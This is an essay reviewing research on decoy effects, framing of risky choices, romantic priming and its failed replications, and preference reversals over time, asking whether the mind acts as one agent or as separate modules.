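Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that the decoy can help people choose well. They assume that people can only roughly estimate what an option is worth but can often tell which of two options is better on a single attribute.

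Douglas Wedell tested this effect with gambles. An 83 per cent chance of $12 is worth $9.96 on average, and a 67 per cent chance of $15 is worth $10.05. Few people can work out this difference in their heads, but anyone can see that the first gamble is better than a 78 per cent chance of $10, and that the second is better than a 62 per cent chance of $13. These worse gambles served as decoys, offered as a third option. In about 20 per cent of cases, people picked whichever gamble was clearly better than the decoy, and switched when the decoy changed.

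Knowing that A is better than D can be evidence that A is also better than B. Suppose that A, B and D are each equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100, independently of one another, and that we know only that A is worth more than D. On average, A is then worth $67, B $50 and D $33. A has a 2/3 chance of being the best of the three, so we should choose it. In practice people also have rough estimates of what each option is worth, and the more accurate these are, the less the comparison adds. Howes and colleagues built a model that combines the estimates with the comparison. It showed preference reversals like people's, and it earned more on average than a model that used the estimates alone.

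This explanation fits a single agent well, since using everything it knows is what leads the agent to reverse its choice. On this view the error is a side effect of a good general method, as it is in the account of illusions as products of sound inference. The explanation also implies that the effect should fade when one option is clearly better than the other, and *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* reports that it does.

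One objection is that the researcher in these experiments creates the decoy by making a worse copy of the target. The target's advantage over that copy is not evidence about the competitor, so a person who knew how the experiment worked should ignore it. Howes and colleagues could answer that people bring habits from everyday life, where options usually aren't designed to mislead them, although shops sometimes do design them that way.

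Experience can apparently change the attraction effect. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* reports that the effect occurred in proportion to how well the decoy predicted which option would turn out better. We would expect this if people learn how useful the decoy is as evidence. It would be surprising if the effect came from an encapsulated module that produced it regardless of what the person had learned.

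A foraging animal may also have a reason to pay attention to food it won't eat. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) points out that the food available now is a clue to what will be available soon. An animal that gathers food as fast as possible can therefore change its choice between two foods when a third appears.

### How robust is the effect?

Most of the evidence for the attraction effect comes from people choosing between options described by pairs of numbers. Shoppers usually judge products in other ways, such as looking at a television's picture or tasting a drink. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people learned about at least one attribute without numbers, for example by seeing or tasting it. The studies had between 68 and 681 participants each, and none found an attraction effect.

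Frederick and colleagues then kept the options the same and changed only how they displayed one attribute. They showed a gamble's chance of winning as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as either a rating or a photograph.

| Target | Display | Chose the target without a decoy | Chose the target with a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
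| 28% chance of $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The decoy worked with numbers but not with pictures. With the photographs it may even have backfired, though this result was not quite significant, and an online replication with about 4,000 people found no effect in either direction. When people rated the photographs before choosing, a small attraction effect returned, from 34 to 41 per cent. Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate several well-known demonstrations, including the experiment with rectangles and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely's report that a decoy had raised an option's share among his business students from 32 to 84 per cent. Yang and Lynn raised similar doubts about the effect in consumer choices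 in the same year.

A repulsion effect occurs when a decoy lowers the target's share. In one of the 19 studies, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share of normal grape from 53 to 39 per cent (*p* = 0.06). *Deviations of rational choice* suggests why a bad version of something might put people off the good one. Adding a small clementine to a choice between an orange and a fruit-flavoured sweet might draw attention to how fresh and healthy citrus fruit is. If the clementine is going mouldy, it might instead remind people that fruit goes off and sweets don't.

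Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the effect should occur only when people have no strong prior preference between the target and the competitor, can see that the target dominates the decoy, weigh the attributes in fairly similar ways, and don't strongly like or dislike the decoy. These conditions are reasonable, and several follow from the theories above. But a later test with films met them all and still found an effect of zero, as Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava acknowledge in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025).

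Rath and colleagues think many of the failures have a simpler cause, which is that the competitor also beat the decoy. Suppose one rectangle is 10 units wide and 5 high, another is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. Measured by width and height, only the wide rectangle dominates the decoy, because the tall one is narrower than the decoy. But people judging area see two rectangles of 50 square units and one of 40. If they compare the options in pairs, both larger rectangles beat the decoy, so the decoy gives neither an advantage.

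Researchers tested the effect with star-like shapes, for which it was much easier to see that the target beat the decoy than that the competitor beat it. The stars produced an attraction effect when the three shapes were arranged in a triangle, a layout in which earlier researchers had found repulsion with rectangles. This time, rectangles in that layout produced no effect overall. The layout may matter too, since *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) notes that moving the options around on the screen can cancel or reverse context effects.

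This explanation could also apply to the drinks, though Rath and colleagues didn't test them. Somebody who tastes watered-down grape will probably think that both normal grape and normal cherry are better. Whether the explanation applies to the wheels is less clear, because the decoy offered a chance of $30 instead of $33 and the dominance was easy to see in both displays.

Even where the effect occurs, it is often small and varies from person to person. *Attraction to similar options* reports that 38 people chose the target 52 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected if there were no effect. Only 7 of them differed significantly from 50 per cent, and 2 of those 7 showed repulsion, choosing the target less than half the time. We would expect about 2 of the 38 to differ that much by chance. If the mind switched between systems with different goals whenever a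 decoy appeared, the effects ought to be larger and more consistent than this.

*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* reports that context has less effect when people say what they would pay for each option than when they choose one. If the decoy gave control to a system with different preferences, the prices should shift about as much as the choices do. If it mainly affects how people compare the options, the prices should shift less, because people can put a price on a beer without comparing it with the others on the shelf.

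## Risk choices that change with wording, group size and primed motives

In his book, Kurzban uses a similar decoy experiment, with pens, to argue that people don't really have preferences. According to *Modular Mind* (2018), an online summary of the book, he thinks that cues in a situation determine which module governs a choice. An attractive stranger activates modules for finding a mate, a predator activates modules for escaping, and a brownie on the desk helps an impatient module for getting calories immediately.

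Choices about risk are a good test of this idea, because experimenters can change the cues and leave the odds and the stakes alone.

### Are modules simpler than a list of preferences?

In the London Review of Books, Fodor objected that separate modules are no simpler than a list of preferences. If ten yes-or-no features of a setting, such as whether it is morning and whether there is already tea on the table, affect whether someone wants coffee, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. A list needs 1,024 entries for coffee alone, and a mind with a separate module for each setting needs 1,024 modules.

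Kurzban's best reply is that he needs only a few modules, each with its own conditions of use. Similarly, Li, Kenrick and colleagues (2012) propose in *Economic Decision Biases and Fundamental Motivations* that the brain has several decision systems for problems our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as avoiding danger, finding a mate and looking after children, and that the situation determines which system is in control. If there are seven systems and ten features of the situation, 70 numbers are enough to specify how strongly each feature activates each system.

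This answers Fodor's arithmetic, but a unitary agent can save just as much, because the saving comes from replacing a list with a rule, and either kind of mind can follow a rule. A unitary agent could start with a basic liking for coffee and add or subtract an amount for each of the ten features, which takes only eleven numbers.

The reply does imply, though, that if a few systems take turns controlling behaviour, a cue that activates one of them should change many apparently unrelated choices. Thinking about romance, for example, might change how much people mind losing money.

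### The disease problem

The best-known case of a risky choice that depends on its description involves no change of motive. Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between these programmes:

- A: 200 people will be saved.
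- B: there is a 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will.

Another group of 155 read the same story with different programmes:

- C: 400 people will die.
- D: there is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

A and C describe the same outcome, as do B and D, yet 72 per cent of the first group chose the sure option and only 22 per cent of the second. Chance can't explain this difference, because random variation would affect both groups alike. Each student saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but the wording must have changed the choice of about half of them.

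Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. The difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels bigger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120, and the same goes for losses. When the options are described in terms of people "saved", readers tend to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, but when the options say how many will "die", they tend to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

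To see how this reverses the choice, suppose that the value of a gain is its square root and the value of a loss is minus its square root. The options are then worth

A: √200 = 14.1,

B: 1/3 × √600 = 8.2,

C: −√400 = −20.0,

D: −2/3 × √600 = −16.3.

A is better than B, but D is better than C. Prospect theory also makes losses count for more than equal gains, but this multiplies the values of C and D by the same number, so it doesn't change which is better. According to the theory, people give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities. This makes gamble B less attractive and gamble D less frightening, so it doesn't reverse the result either.

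So a single system with one value curve can give both answers. It still falls short of the ideal unitary agent, which would notice that saving 200 of 600 people means letting 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman compare the effect to two mountains whose apparent heights depend on where the viewer stands. The same viewer can see a different mountain as taller from each side of the valley.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that people can fail to combine facts in front of them. They asked 150 students to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three per cent took the sure gain and the risky loss, and 3 per cent took the risky gain and the sure loss.

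Added together, the popular pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, so it wins more and loses less. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined bets to 86 other students, all of them chose the better one. People who chose the popular pair hadn't done the addition, a mistake that a unitary agent with limited time or patience could also make. They don't have a system that prefers the worse combination and ignores the evidence.

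### Does "200 saved" mean "at least 200"?

Readers may interpret the two wordings differently. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so someone might take it to mean that at least 200 will survive, and "400 people will die" might mean at least 400. Suppose readers therefore expect 250 survivors from A and 450 deaths from C. The gambles still average 200 survivors and 400 deaths, so A is better than B and C is worse than D. A reader who just wanted to save as many lives as possible could then reverse their choice without being irrational.

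Researchers can test this by stating both halves of the sure option: 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. In earlier studies that did so, the effect usually disappeared, but most had fewer than 100 participants. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete descriptions, people took the gamble in 23.8 per cent of choices when the wording was about gains and 47.5 per cent when it was about losses. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 per cent.

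Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the effect but left a difference of about ten points. The "at least" reading can't explain the remaining difference, because a complete description leaves nothing to guess. It may not fully explain the reduction either, since completing a description also changes how good or bad it sounds.

DeKay's other conditions suggest that this matters a lot. He varied whether each option mentioned its good half, its bad half or both. When the choice was between "200 people are saved" and "a 2/3 chance that no people are saved", only 11 per cent of choices were for the gamble. When it was between "400 people die" and "a 1/3 chance that no people die", 82 per cent were. He could also reverse the usual effect. People took the gamble in 62 per cent of choices when the gain wording mentioned only the sure option's bad half and the gamble's good half,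 and in 21 per cent when the loss wording did the opposite. (These descriptions use the numbers from the original disease problem. The actual scenarios had other numbers.)

These results are a problem for prospect theory, which doesn't specify how people should treat a phrase like "400 people will not be saved". They are less of a problem for the view that the mind is one agent, because one system could easily follow the rule that best fitted DeKay's data. That rule scores each description by how positive or negative it is and compares the scores, treating "not saved" as milder than "none saved".

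The basic effect replicates. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 74 per cent of one online sample chose the sure option when the wording was about saving people, compared with 41 per cent when it was about deaths. But wording about losses doesn't always make most people take risks. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a replication of a related problem, 84 per cent of people avoided risk when the outcomes were gains, and 56 per cent still avoided it when they were losses.

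### Six lives or six hundred

The psychologist X. T. Wang thought the wording mattered so much because people find it hard to care about 600 strangers. According to Shimizu and Udagawa (2011), in *A re-examination of the effect of contextual group size on people's attitude*, Wang's theory is that people rank the cues in a problem and use the important ones first. A cue ranks high if it was a good guide to particular risks in evolution and everyday life. People associate a group of 6 or 60 with relatives and close companions, so they rely on the group's size and ignore the wording. When the group is 600 or 6,000, nobody in particular comes to mind, so they fall back on the wording. *The Risks We Dread* quotes Wang's term for how people treat small groups, a "live or die together" rationality.

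Wang and Johnston tested this in 1995 by changing the number of people with the disease. The sure option always saved a third of them, and the gamble always had a 1/3 chance of saving everyone. Shimizu and Udagawa later ran two much larger tests in Japan, one in face-to-face interviews with a random sample of voters and the other in an online survey. The table shows how many people chose the gamble.

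| Study | People at risk | Wording about saving | Wording about deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Johnston | 600 | 40.0% | 68.0% |
| | 60 | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| | 6 | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Japanese interviews | 600 | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| | 60 | 32.6% | 58.4% |
| | 6 | 43.4% | 54.0% |
| Japanese online survey | 600 | 29.6% | 46.8% |
| | 60 | 34.3% | 47.5% |
| | 6 | 43.6% | 63.8% |

In Wang and Johnston's study, the wording made a difference of 28 percentage points when the problem involved 600 people and 6 points when it involved six. With only 50 students in each condition, the gap between the two effects has a standard error of about 13 points, so the study alone is weak evidence that the effect shrinks with group size. But Wang found a similar pattern in two more studies, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

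The Japanese studies confirmed only half of Wang's finding. People took more risks when fewer lives were at stake, whichever wording they read. But the effect of the wording didn't shrink significantly for smaller groups. In the online survey, it was 20 points for six people and 17 for 600. Nearly a third of the people in the interviews gave no answer, so those results may not represent all voters. Still, the online survey had 1,893 answers, and its results agreed with those of the interviews.

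Wang's theory also implies that wording should affect people least when the lives at stake are their own family's. In Shimizu and Udagawa (2018), *Is human life worth peanuts?*, 1,049 people rated the two options when the patients were 600 people, six people, six friends or a family of six. For the 600, 28 per cent leaned at all towards the gamble when the wording was about saving lives, and 41 per cent when it was about deaths. For the family, the figures were 42 and 60 per cent. People took more risks for their family, but the wording still made an 18-point difference.

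Bloomfield (2006), in *Group size and the framing effect*, gives another reason to doubt that caring more about the victims makes people ignore the wording. Without pictures, the wording of the problems affected choices about people but not about animals. DeKay, however, found an effect in all his scenarios, including one about animals in a wildfire.

People do seem more willing to gamble for a small group, but this needn't come from a module for protecting relatives. Someone might think that a family of six loses much more than two thirds of its value if only two members survive. If saving all six is worth four times as much as saving two, a 1/3 chance of saving everyone is worth 4/3 as much as the sure option. A single agent who felt this way about families but not about crowds would gamble to save a family and take the sure option for a crowd.

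Brain scans don't settle whether one system or separate modules produce these choices. *Framing effects* reports that the right insula and right parietal lobe were distinctively active when the group was small, and attributes the choices to a "kith-and-kin" rationality. But a single system that responded more emotionally when fewer people were at risk could also show activity that differed with group size.

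### Romance, danger and losing money

Kenrick and the psychologist Vladas Griskevicius, another of Li's co-authors, go further. They think a person has several "subselves", each with its own goals, and that cues such as an attractive face or a threatening noise activate one of them. If so, even cues that have nothing to do with a decision could change it.

Li and colleagues tested this with loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. They reasoned that it would have helped ancestors who lived close to starvation, because losing food could kill them while a little extra did less good. Danger should therefore make people more loss-averse. But men looking for a mate may have gained more by taking chances and standing out, so a mating motive should make them less loss-averse. They expected no such drop in women, who on average invest more in each child and are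 choosier about short-term partners.

In their third experiment, 211 heterosexual students, 134 of them women, read one of three stories and imagined themselves in it. In the romantic story, the reader meets a desirable person and spends the day with them, and the day ends with a passionate kiss. In the frightening story, the reader is alone in a house at night, hears noises and realises that an intruder is about to enter the bedroom. In the neutral story, the reader tidies a desk and files papers.

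Half the students then rated how happy or unhappy they would be to gain $50, $100, $200 and $400, on a scale from −5 to +5. They also rated moving up 10 to 40 percentile points in personal wealth. The other half rated losses of the same sizes. Li and colleagues compared how strongly the students felt about the gains and the losses.

Men who had read the romantic story were less loss-averse than men who had read about the desk (*p* = 0.047), and cared more about gains than losses. The romantic story made no significant difference to women. The frightening story made the students more loss-averse (*p* = 0.02), with no significant difference between the sexes. In two earlier experiments, with 170 and 113 students, a romantic story also reduced loss aversion only in men.

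The design helps rule out excitement alone as the explanation, because the two exciting stories had opposite effects on men. The stories also contained no information about money, so it is hard to see why they would influence an agent that considers only what is relevant. However, the experiment had only 77 men across six groups, or about 13 in each, and the key result for men only just reached significance.

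### The replications

In *Romance, risk, and replication* (2015), David Shanks and colleagues analysed 43 effects of romantic cues on spending and risk-taking, from 15 published articles, and ran eight replication experiments.

Their analysis used a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its precision. Results from small, imprecise studies should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect, and results from large studies should cluster near it. If researchers or journals leave out small studies that found nothing, one side of the funnel is missing. Here the asymmetry was extreme (*p* < 0.0001), and Discover's *Reproducibility Crisis* compared the graph to an avalanche. The same pattern can arise if researchers try several analyses and report only the one that finds an effect.

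None of the eight replications found a significant effect. In one, Shanks's team repeated Li and colleagues' work with 650 people, following a plan registered in advance. Shanks and Vadillo (2019) explain in *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed* that the participants were loss-averse overall, so the measure was sensitive enough to detect loss aversion. But the 222 people given the romantic cue were no less loss-averse than the 222 in the control group. This was true of men and women, and of young and old.

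Jill Sundie, Kenrick and two colleagues replied in 2018 that the effects depend on circumstances, and that Shanks's team had tested people as old as 60 and some who weren't heterosexual. These are reasonable concerns when testing a theory of mating, but Shanks and Vadillo found that age made no difference in the large experiment. In two other experiments, leaving out the 12 of 235 participants who had identified as homosexual didn't change the results. They also pointed out that when dozens of laboratories repeated similar experiments on whether reminders of money change behaviour, the results hardly varied between countries as different as Malaysia, Brazil and the United States.

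Sundie's team also objected that Shanks had picked out certain effects from each article. When they included all 144 available effects, the funnel looked much more symmetrical. But the original researchers had expected many of the added effects, such as effects on women, to be zero. Researchers have little reason to hide such results, so these results fill in the missing side of the funnel. Shanks and Vadillo simulated studies in which no effect existed and only the main results had to be significant for publication. When they added 100 unselected results, the usual test missed the bias about two thirds of the time.

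Another of the critics' analyses supports Shanks's side. They estimated that the published studies had a 37 per cent chance of detecting the effects they tested for. At that rate, more than six in ten tests should have failed even if the effects were real, but almost all the published ones succeeded. Shanks and Vadillo put the chance at only 22 per cent after removing tests they thought unsuitable. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack had independently reached the same conclusion about the literature in Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016).

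A small effect might remain. The average of all 144 effects, corrected for selective publication, was 0.12 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. This average mixes many different outcomes, so it isn't evidence for any particular effect, and certainly not for one large enough to eliminate loss aversion in men.

Some later experiments have had positive results. Shanks and Vadillo acknowledge a preregistered 2017 study by Chiou and colleagues in which pictures of the opposite sex affected men's self-control, generosity and honesty but not women's. *New psychology research finds romantic cues reduce self-control and increase risky behavior* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Heng Li in China. In one, 151 adults chose between tickets for a garden exhibition and for bungee jumping. About 74 per cent of those who had seen romantic advertisements chose the bungee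 jump, compared with 53 per cent of those who had seen technology advertisements.

Heng Li attributes this to reduced self-control. In his last experiment, which had only 90 people in four groups, a romantic story made people more likely to choose the bungee jump if they read it in a dormitory but not if they read it in a library. Even if the result is sound, it doesn't favour a mating module in particular, because romance could have weakened general self-control. These studies are a reason to keep testing romantic cues, but they don't restore confidence in the finding about loss aversion, which failed in the one large direct test.

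### What would favour separate motive systems?

If it held up, Li and colleagues' result would be the strongest evidence for separate systems among these studies. A romantic story and an intruder are irrelevant to the value of $100, but they changed men's attitudes to money in the way a theory of separate motives had predicted. A theory that treats context as an input to one system could accommodate the result, but would have given little reason to expect it.

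A single system could easily produce the pattern Li and colleagues reported, however. Suppose a gain of *x* dollars is worth *x* and a loss of *x* dollars is worth −*λx*, where *λ* measures loss aversion. To use invented values, the pattern would appear if *λ* were normally 2, fell to 0.9 when a man was thinking about romance and rose to 3 when he was frightened. Hunger similarly changes how much people want food without putting a different self in charge.

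Better evidence would come from showing that the mind switches between systems instead of adjusting one. Suppose a weak romantic cue puts a bold system in control half the time and a cautious one the other half. The bold system accepts a certain kind of bet 80 per cent of the time, and the cautious one 20 per cent. If a person considers two such bets in quick succession and the same system handles both, the answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. If the cue instead moved a single system halfway between bold and cautious, the person would accept each bet half the time, and the answers would match only 50 per cent of the time. Experimenters would have to test the same people repeatedly, because lasting differences between people would also make answers match more often.

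Even this result could come from one agent switching between two moods. To support Kurzban's view, people would also have to know different things in each mood. If people learned the odds of a bet while calm and then couldn't use them after the story about the intruder, even when reminded, that would be much better evidence of separate believers than any change in how much they minded losing.

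## The locked refrigerator: preferences that reverse over time

Some people lock the refrigerator at bedtime so that they can't raid it during the night. The economist Steven Landsburg counted this among the mysteries of the universe. Kurzban discusses it early in his book because a unitary agent seems to have no use for the lock. Someone who doesn't want a midnight snack can just not eat one, and someone who does want one has no reason to prevent it.

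A person who always picks the best option available can't gain by having fewer options, because everything in the smaller set was already available in the larger one. A refrigerator lock costs money and removes an option, so this person should never buy one. Yet people often pay to restrict themselves. Christmas clubs, savings accounts that hold a customer's money until December, attracted savers for many years although they paid no interest. In *The Intimate Contest for Self Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling mentions people who have their jaws wired shut and a company dining room that served only lunches ordered at 9.30, soon after breakfast.

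Landsburg's own solution, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a piece for Econlib (2007), is that a taste for self-control attracts a partner. A husband or wife bears some of the consequences of midnight snacks, so people prefer a partner who fights the urge. Caplan objects that a partner with a small appetite would be better still, and asks why evolution didn't favour that instead. He suspects that many people say they want to change only because others judge an unrepentant drunk more harshly than a sorry one. That may be true of people who only talk about changing, but a lock is better evidence that someone means it, because it keeps the food out of reach.

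In Kurzban's solution, the cues in a situation determine which module governs a choice. Our ancestors often went hungry, so natural selection gave us systems that make us eat rich food whenever we find it. Other systems let us learn that too much of it is bad for us. After dinner, the health-related systems govern the choice, and the person locks the refrigerator. At midnight, hunger and the nearby food favour the systems for eating. For the same reason, Kurzban advises against going to the supermarket hungry.

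In his short essay *Hypocrisy*, Kurzban argues that if one unified system produced both our words and our actions, they would agree because they would have the same cause. But a single system can predictably disagree with its earlier self.

### How one agent can change its mind on schedule

Economists usually assume that people discount future rewards exponentially, so that each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. A reward of size *A* after a delay of *D* days is then worth

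*V* = *A* × *δ*ᴰ,

where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1. Adding ten days to the delay of two rewards multiplies both values by *δ*¹⁰, so whichever was worth more is still worth more. An exponential discounter who prefers 50 now to 100 in three days will also prefer 50 in ten days to 100 in thirteen. Such a person may be wildly impatient but never changes their mind just because time has passed.

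The psychiatrist George Ainslie and others have argued that value falls steeply over the first stretch of waiting and more gently after that. The usual formula for this is hyperbolic:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. Let *k* be 1 per day, which is far higher than most people's choices about money would suggest but keeps the arithmetic easy. Then

50 now is worth 50, and 100 in three days is worth 100/4 = 25;

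50 in ten days is worth 50/11 = 4.5, and 100 in thirteen days is worth 100/14 = 7.1.

This person plans to wait for the 100 but takes the 50 when the time comes. The switch happens when the smaller reward is two days away, because both rewards are then worth about 16.7 (50/3 and 100/6).

The midnight snack is the smaller, sooner reward, and good health is the larger, later one. In the evening both are far enough off that the person prefers health, but at midnight the snack is available immediately and the person prefers it. The economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1956 that people who discount in this way have to plan for their own predictable changes of mind, and locking the refrigerator is one way to do it. The result that fewer options can't make a person better off doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the person will still have the same preferences when they open the door.

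So one formula and one store of information can lead someone to make a sincere promise at dinner and break it at midnight. Kurzban argues in his essay that a unified system couldn't do this.

The formula accounts for how close food is in time, but not for its sight or smell, which can also make people impatient. Heroin addicts discounted both future heroin and future money more steeply just before treatment, when they were craving the drug, than just after it. A fixed *k* doesn't predict this. A unitary theorist can let *k* rise with craving, but a theory in which a motive takes over and spills into unrelated choices predicts it more directly. The romance studies failed to establish this kind of spillover.

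Two systems can also produce the reversal together, even if neither would on its own. Suppose an impatient system halves a reward's value for each day of delay, a patient one reduces it by 10 per cent a day, and the person chooses the reward with the higher total value across the two systems.

| Reward | Impatient system | Patient system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 now | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 in three days | 12.5 | 72.9 | 85.4 |
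| 50 in ten days | 0.05 | 17.43 | 17.48 |
| 100 in thirteen days | 0.01 | 25.42 | 25.43 |

Both systems discount exponentially. The impatient one always prefers the earlier 50, and the patient one always prefers the later 100. When their valuations are added, the total favors the 50 if it is available now but the 100 if both rewards are delayed by ten more days, because the impatient system gives almost no weight to rewards that distant. A reversal is therefore not evidence for either a one-system or a two-system account.

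### Planners, bargains and temptations

Economists and psychologists have proposed several theories that fall between a single self and many modules. In Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's model, from around 1980, a person consists of a far-sighted planner and a series of doers, one for each period, each of whom cares only about immediate pleasure.

Suppose $300 has to last three days, and each day's pleasure is the square root of the amount spent that day. Left alone, the first day's doer spends everything, for a total of √300 = 17.3. Spending $100 a day would give 3 × √100 = 30. Even if the planner has to pay $30 to lock the money away and release it in equal parts, the total is 3 × √90 = 28.5. This explains why people accept a savings account that pays no interest. But the planner, who considers the whole person's interests, looks more like the executive Fodor wanted than like one of Kurzban's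 modules.

Ainslie does without a planner. In his theory, a person's short-term and long-term interests bargain with one another, and the long-term ones win by making each choice stand for many. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1 gets the same choice every ten days, and has to decide when the next 50 is one day away. Taken alone, the 50 is worth 25 and the 100, three days later, is worth 20, so the person takes the 50. But if the person believes that this choice will also settle the next three, the comparison becomes

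50s: 25 + 4.2 + 2.3 + 1.6 = 33.0,

100s: 20 + 6.7 + 4.0 + 2.9 = 33.5.

When the choices are grouped, waiting is better. Grouping wouldn't help an exponential discounter, who would rank every pair in the series the same way.

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, suggest that one choice can settle later ones because people don't remember their past motives and feelings well, so they judge their willpower by what they did. A lapse lowers their opinion of their willpower, which makes holding out next time seem less worthwhile. The theory needs only one agent with an imperfect memory. It also predicts that outside restrictions such as the lock can weaken self-control, because a person kept out of a locked refrigerator learns nothing about whether they could have resisted an open one.

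Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001 that preferences needn't change over time at all. Their agent simply dislikes temptation. Give each food a score *u* for how good a choice it is and a score *v* for how tempting it is. A set of options is then worth

the highest *u* + *v* in the set, minus the highest *v* in the set.

Let salad have *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and let cake have *u* = 5 and *v* = 4. A refrigerator with only salad is worth 10. With both foods in it, the person still eats the salad, because 10 is more than 5 + 4, but the refrigerator is worth only 10 − 4 = 6. The difference of 4 is the effort of resisting the cake. This person would pay to lock up the cake even though they wouldn't eat it. Hyperbolic discounters who were sure they would resist wouldn't pay anything, so in principle an experimenter could tell the two kinds of people apart.

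Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that natural selection might build a creature whose satisfaction depends on food it doesn't eat, even when selection is working as well as it can. Kurzban presents inconsistency as what we should expect from an evolved mind. But if evolution can also give a single agent a dislike of temptation, the fact that the mind evolved doesn't favour separate modules in this case.

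### Looking for two valuation systems in the brain

Since choices alone can't separate these theories, some researchers turned to brain scans. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen tested a two-system theory built on a simplified version of the hyperbolic curve. In this version, a reward available now keeps its full value, and a delayed one is worth

*A* × *β* × *δ*ᴰ,

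where *β* is an extra penalty for anything that isn't immediate. With *β* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0.999 per day, $11 tomorrow is worth $8.79, so $10 today wins. A year from now the penalty applies to both amounts, and the $11 wins.

McClure and colleagues proposed that the two parameters come from different parts of the brain. In their account, the limbic system, which includes regions that respond to rewards, produces the extra pull of immediate rewards, while the lateral prefrontal cortex and connected areas produce the steadier weighing of the future.

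In "Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards" (2004), Samuel McClure and his colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller amount of money and a larger one that came at least two weeks later. The amounts ran from $5 to $40 and the delays from none to six weeks. In some pairs the smaller amount was available at the end of the session, and in others both amounts were delayed. The ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and a few other regions were more active when immediate money was on offer. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were active for all the choices, more so for difficult ones. When immediate money was on offer and people chose to wait, the lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were more active than the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and related regions.

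A single valuation system could produce the first of these results. If immediate money is worth more to people, any region that responds to value will respond more when immediate money is available. McClure and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the effect of value from their data, but they assumed that value falls at a constant 7.5 per cent a week, which makes $20 in two weeks worth about $17 today. If people also multiply the value of anything delayed by 0.8, that $20 is worth only about $14 to them. The correction would then miss part of the extra value of immediate money, and the missed part could look like evidence of a special system for immediate rewards.

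In *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007), Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher had ten people choose repeatedly between $20 now and a larger amount later, with delays of up to six months. They used each person's choices to work out how much that person valued each delayed amount. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with this value. These are largely the regions that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system. But the immediate offer was always $20, so activity in a system that valued only immediate money would not have varied with the value of the delayed amount.

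In a 2010 follow-up, Kable and Glimcher added 60 days to both options. If people discounted hyperbolically from the present, the delay should have made them more patient, but it didn't reliably do so. At least for money, this is a problem for both the hyperbolic formula and the two-system account.

The dispute was still unresolved in 2012, when the review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* reported no agreement about what each region contributes to these choices. Some later work has supported the view that one value signal takes account of both present and future. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* (2024) found, like earlier studies, that the striatum encodes the difference between two options' discounted values. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020) reported an experiment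 that applied magnetic stimulation to a region towards the back of the brain's right side. The results suggested that this region helps people wait by keeping their minds on their own future, and the study also tested whether it does so by influencing value signals in the striatum. If it does, the regions involved in thinking about the future feed into the valuation system instead of competing with it for control.

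The largest test so far is *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 80 brain-scanning studies with 3,235 participants to see which findings recurred in the same places. The most consistent finding was activity that tracked the value of the delayed reward. Of the 24 studies that looked for it, about 62 per cent found a peak in or near the same part of the striatum.

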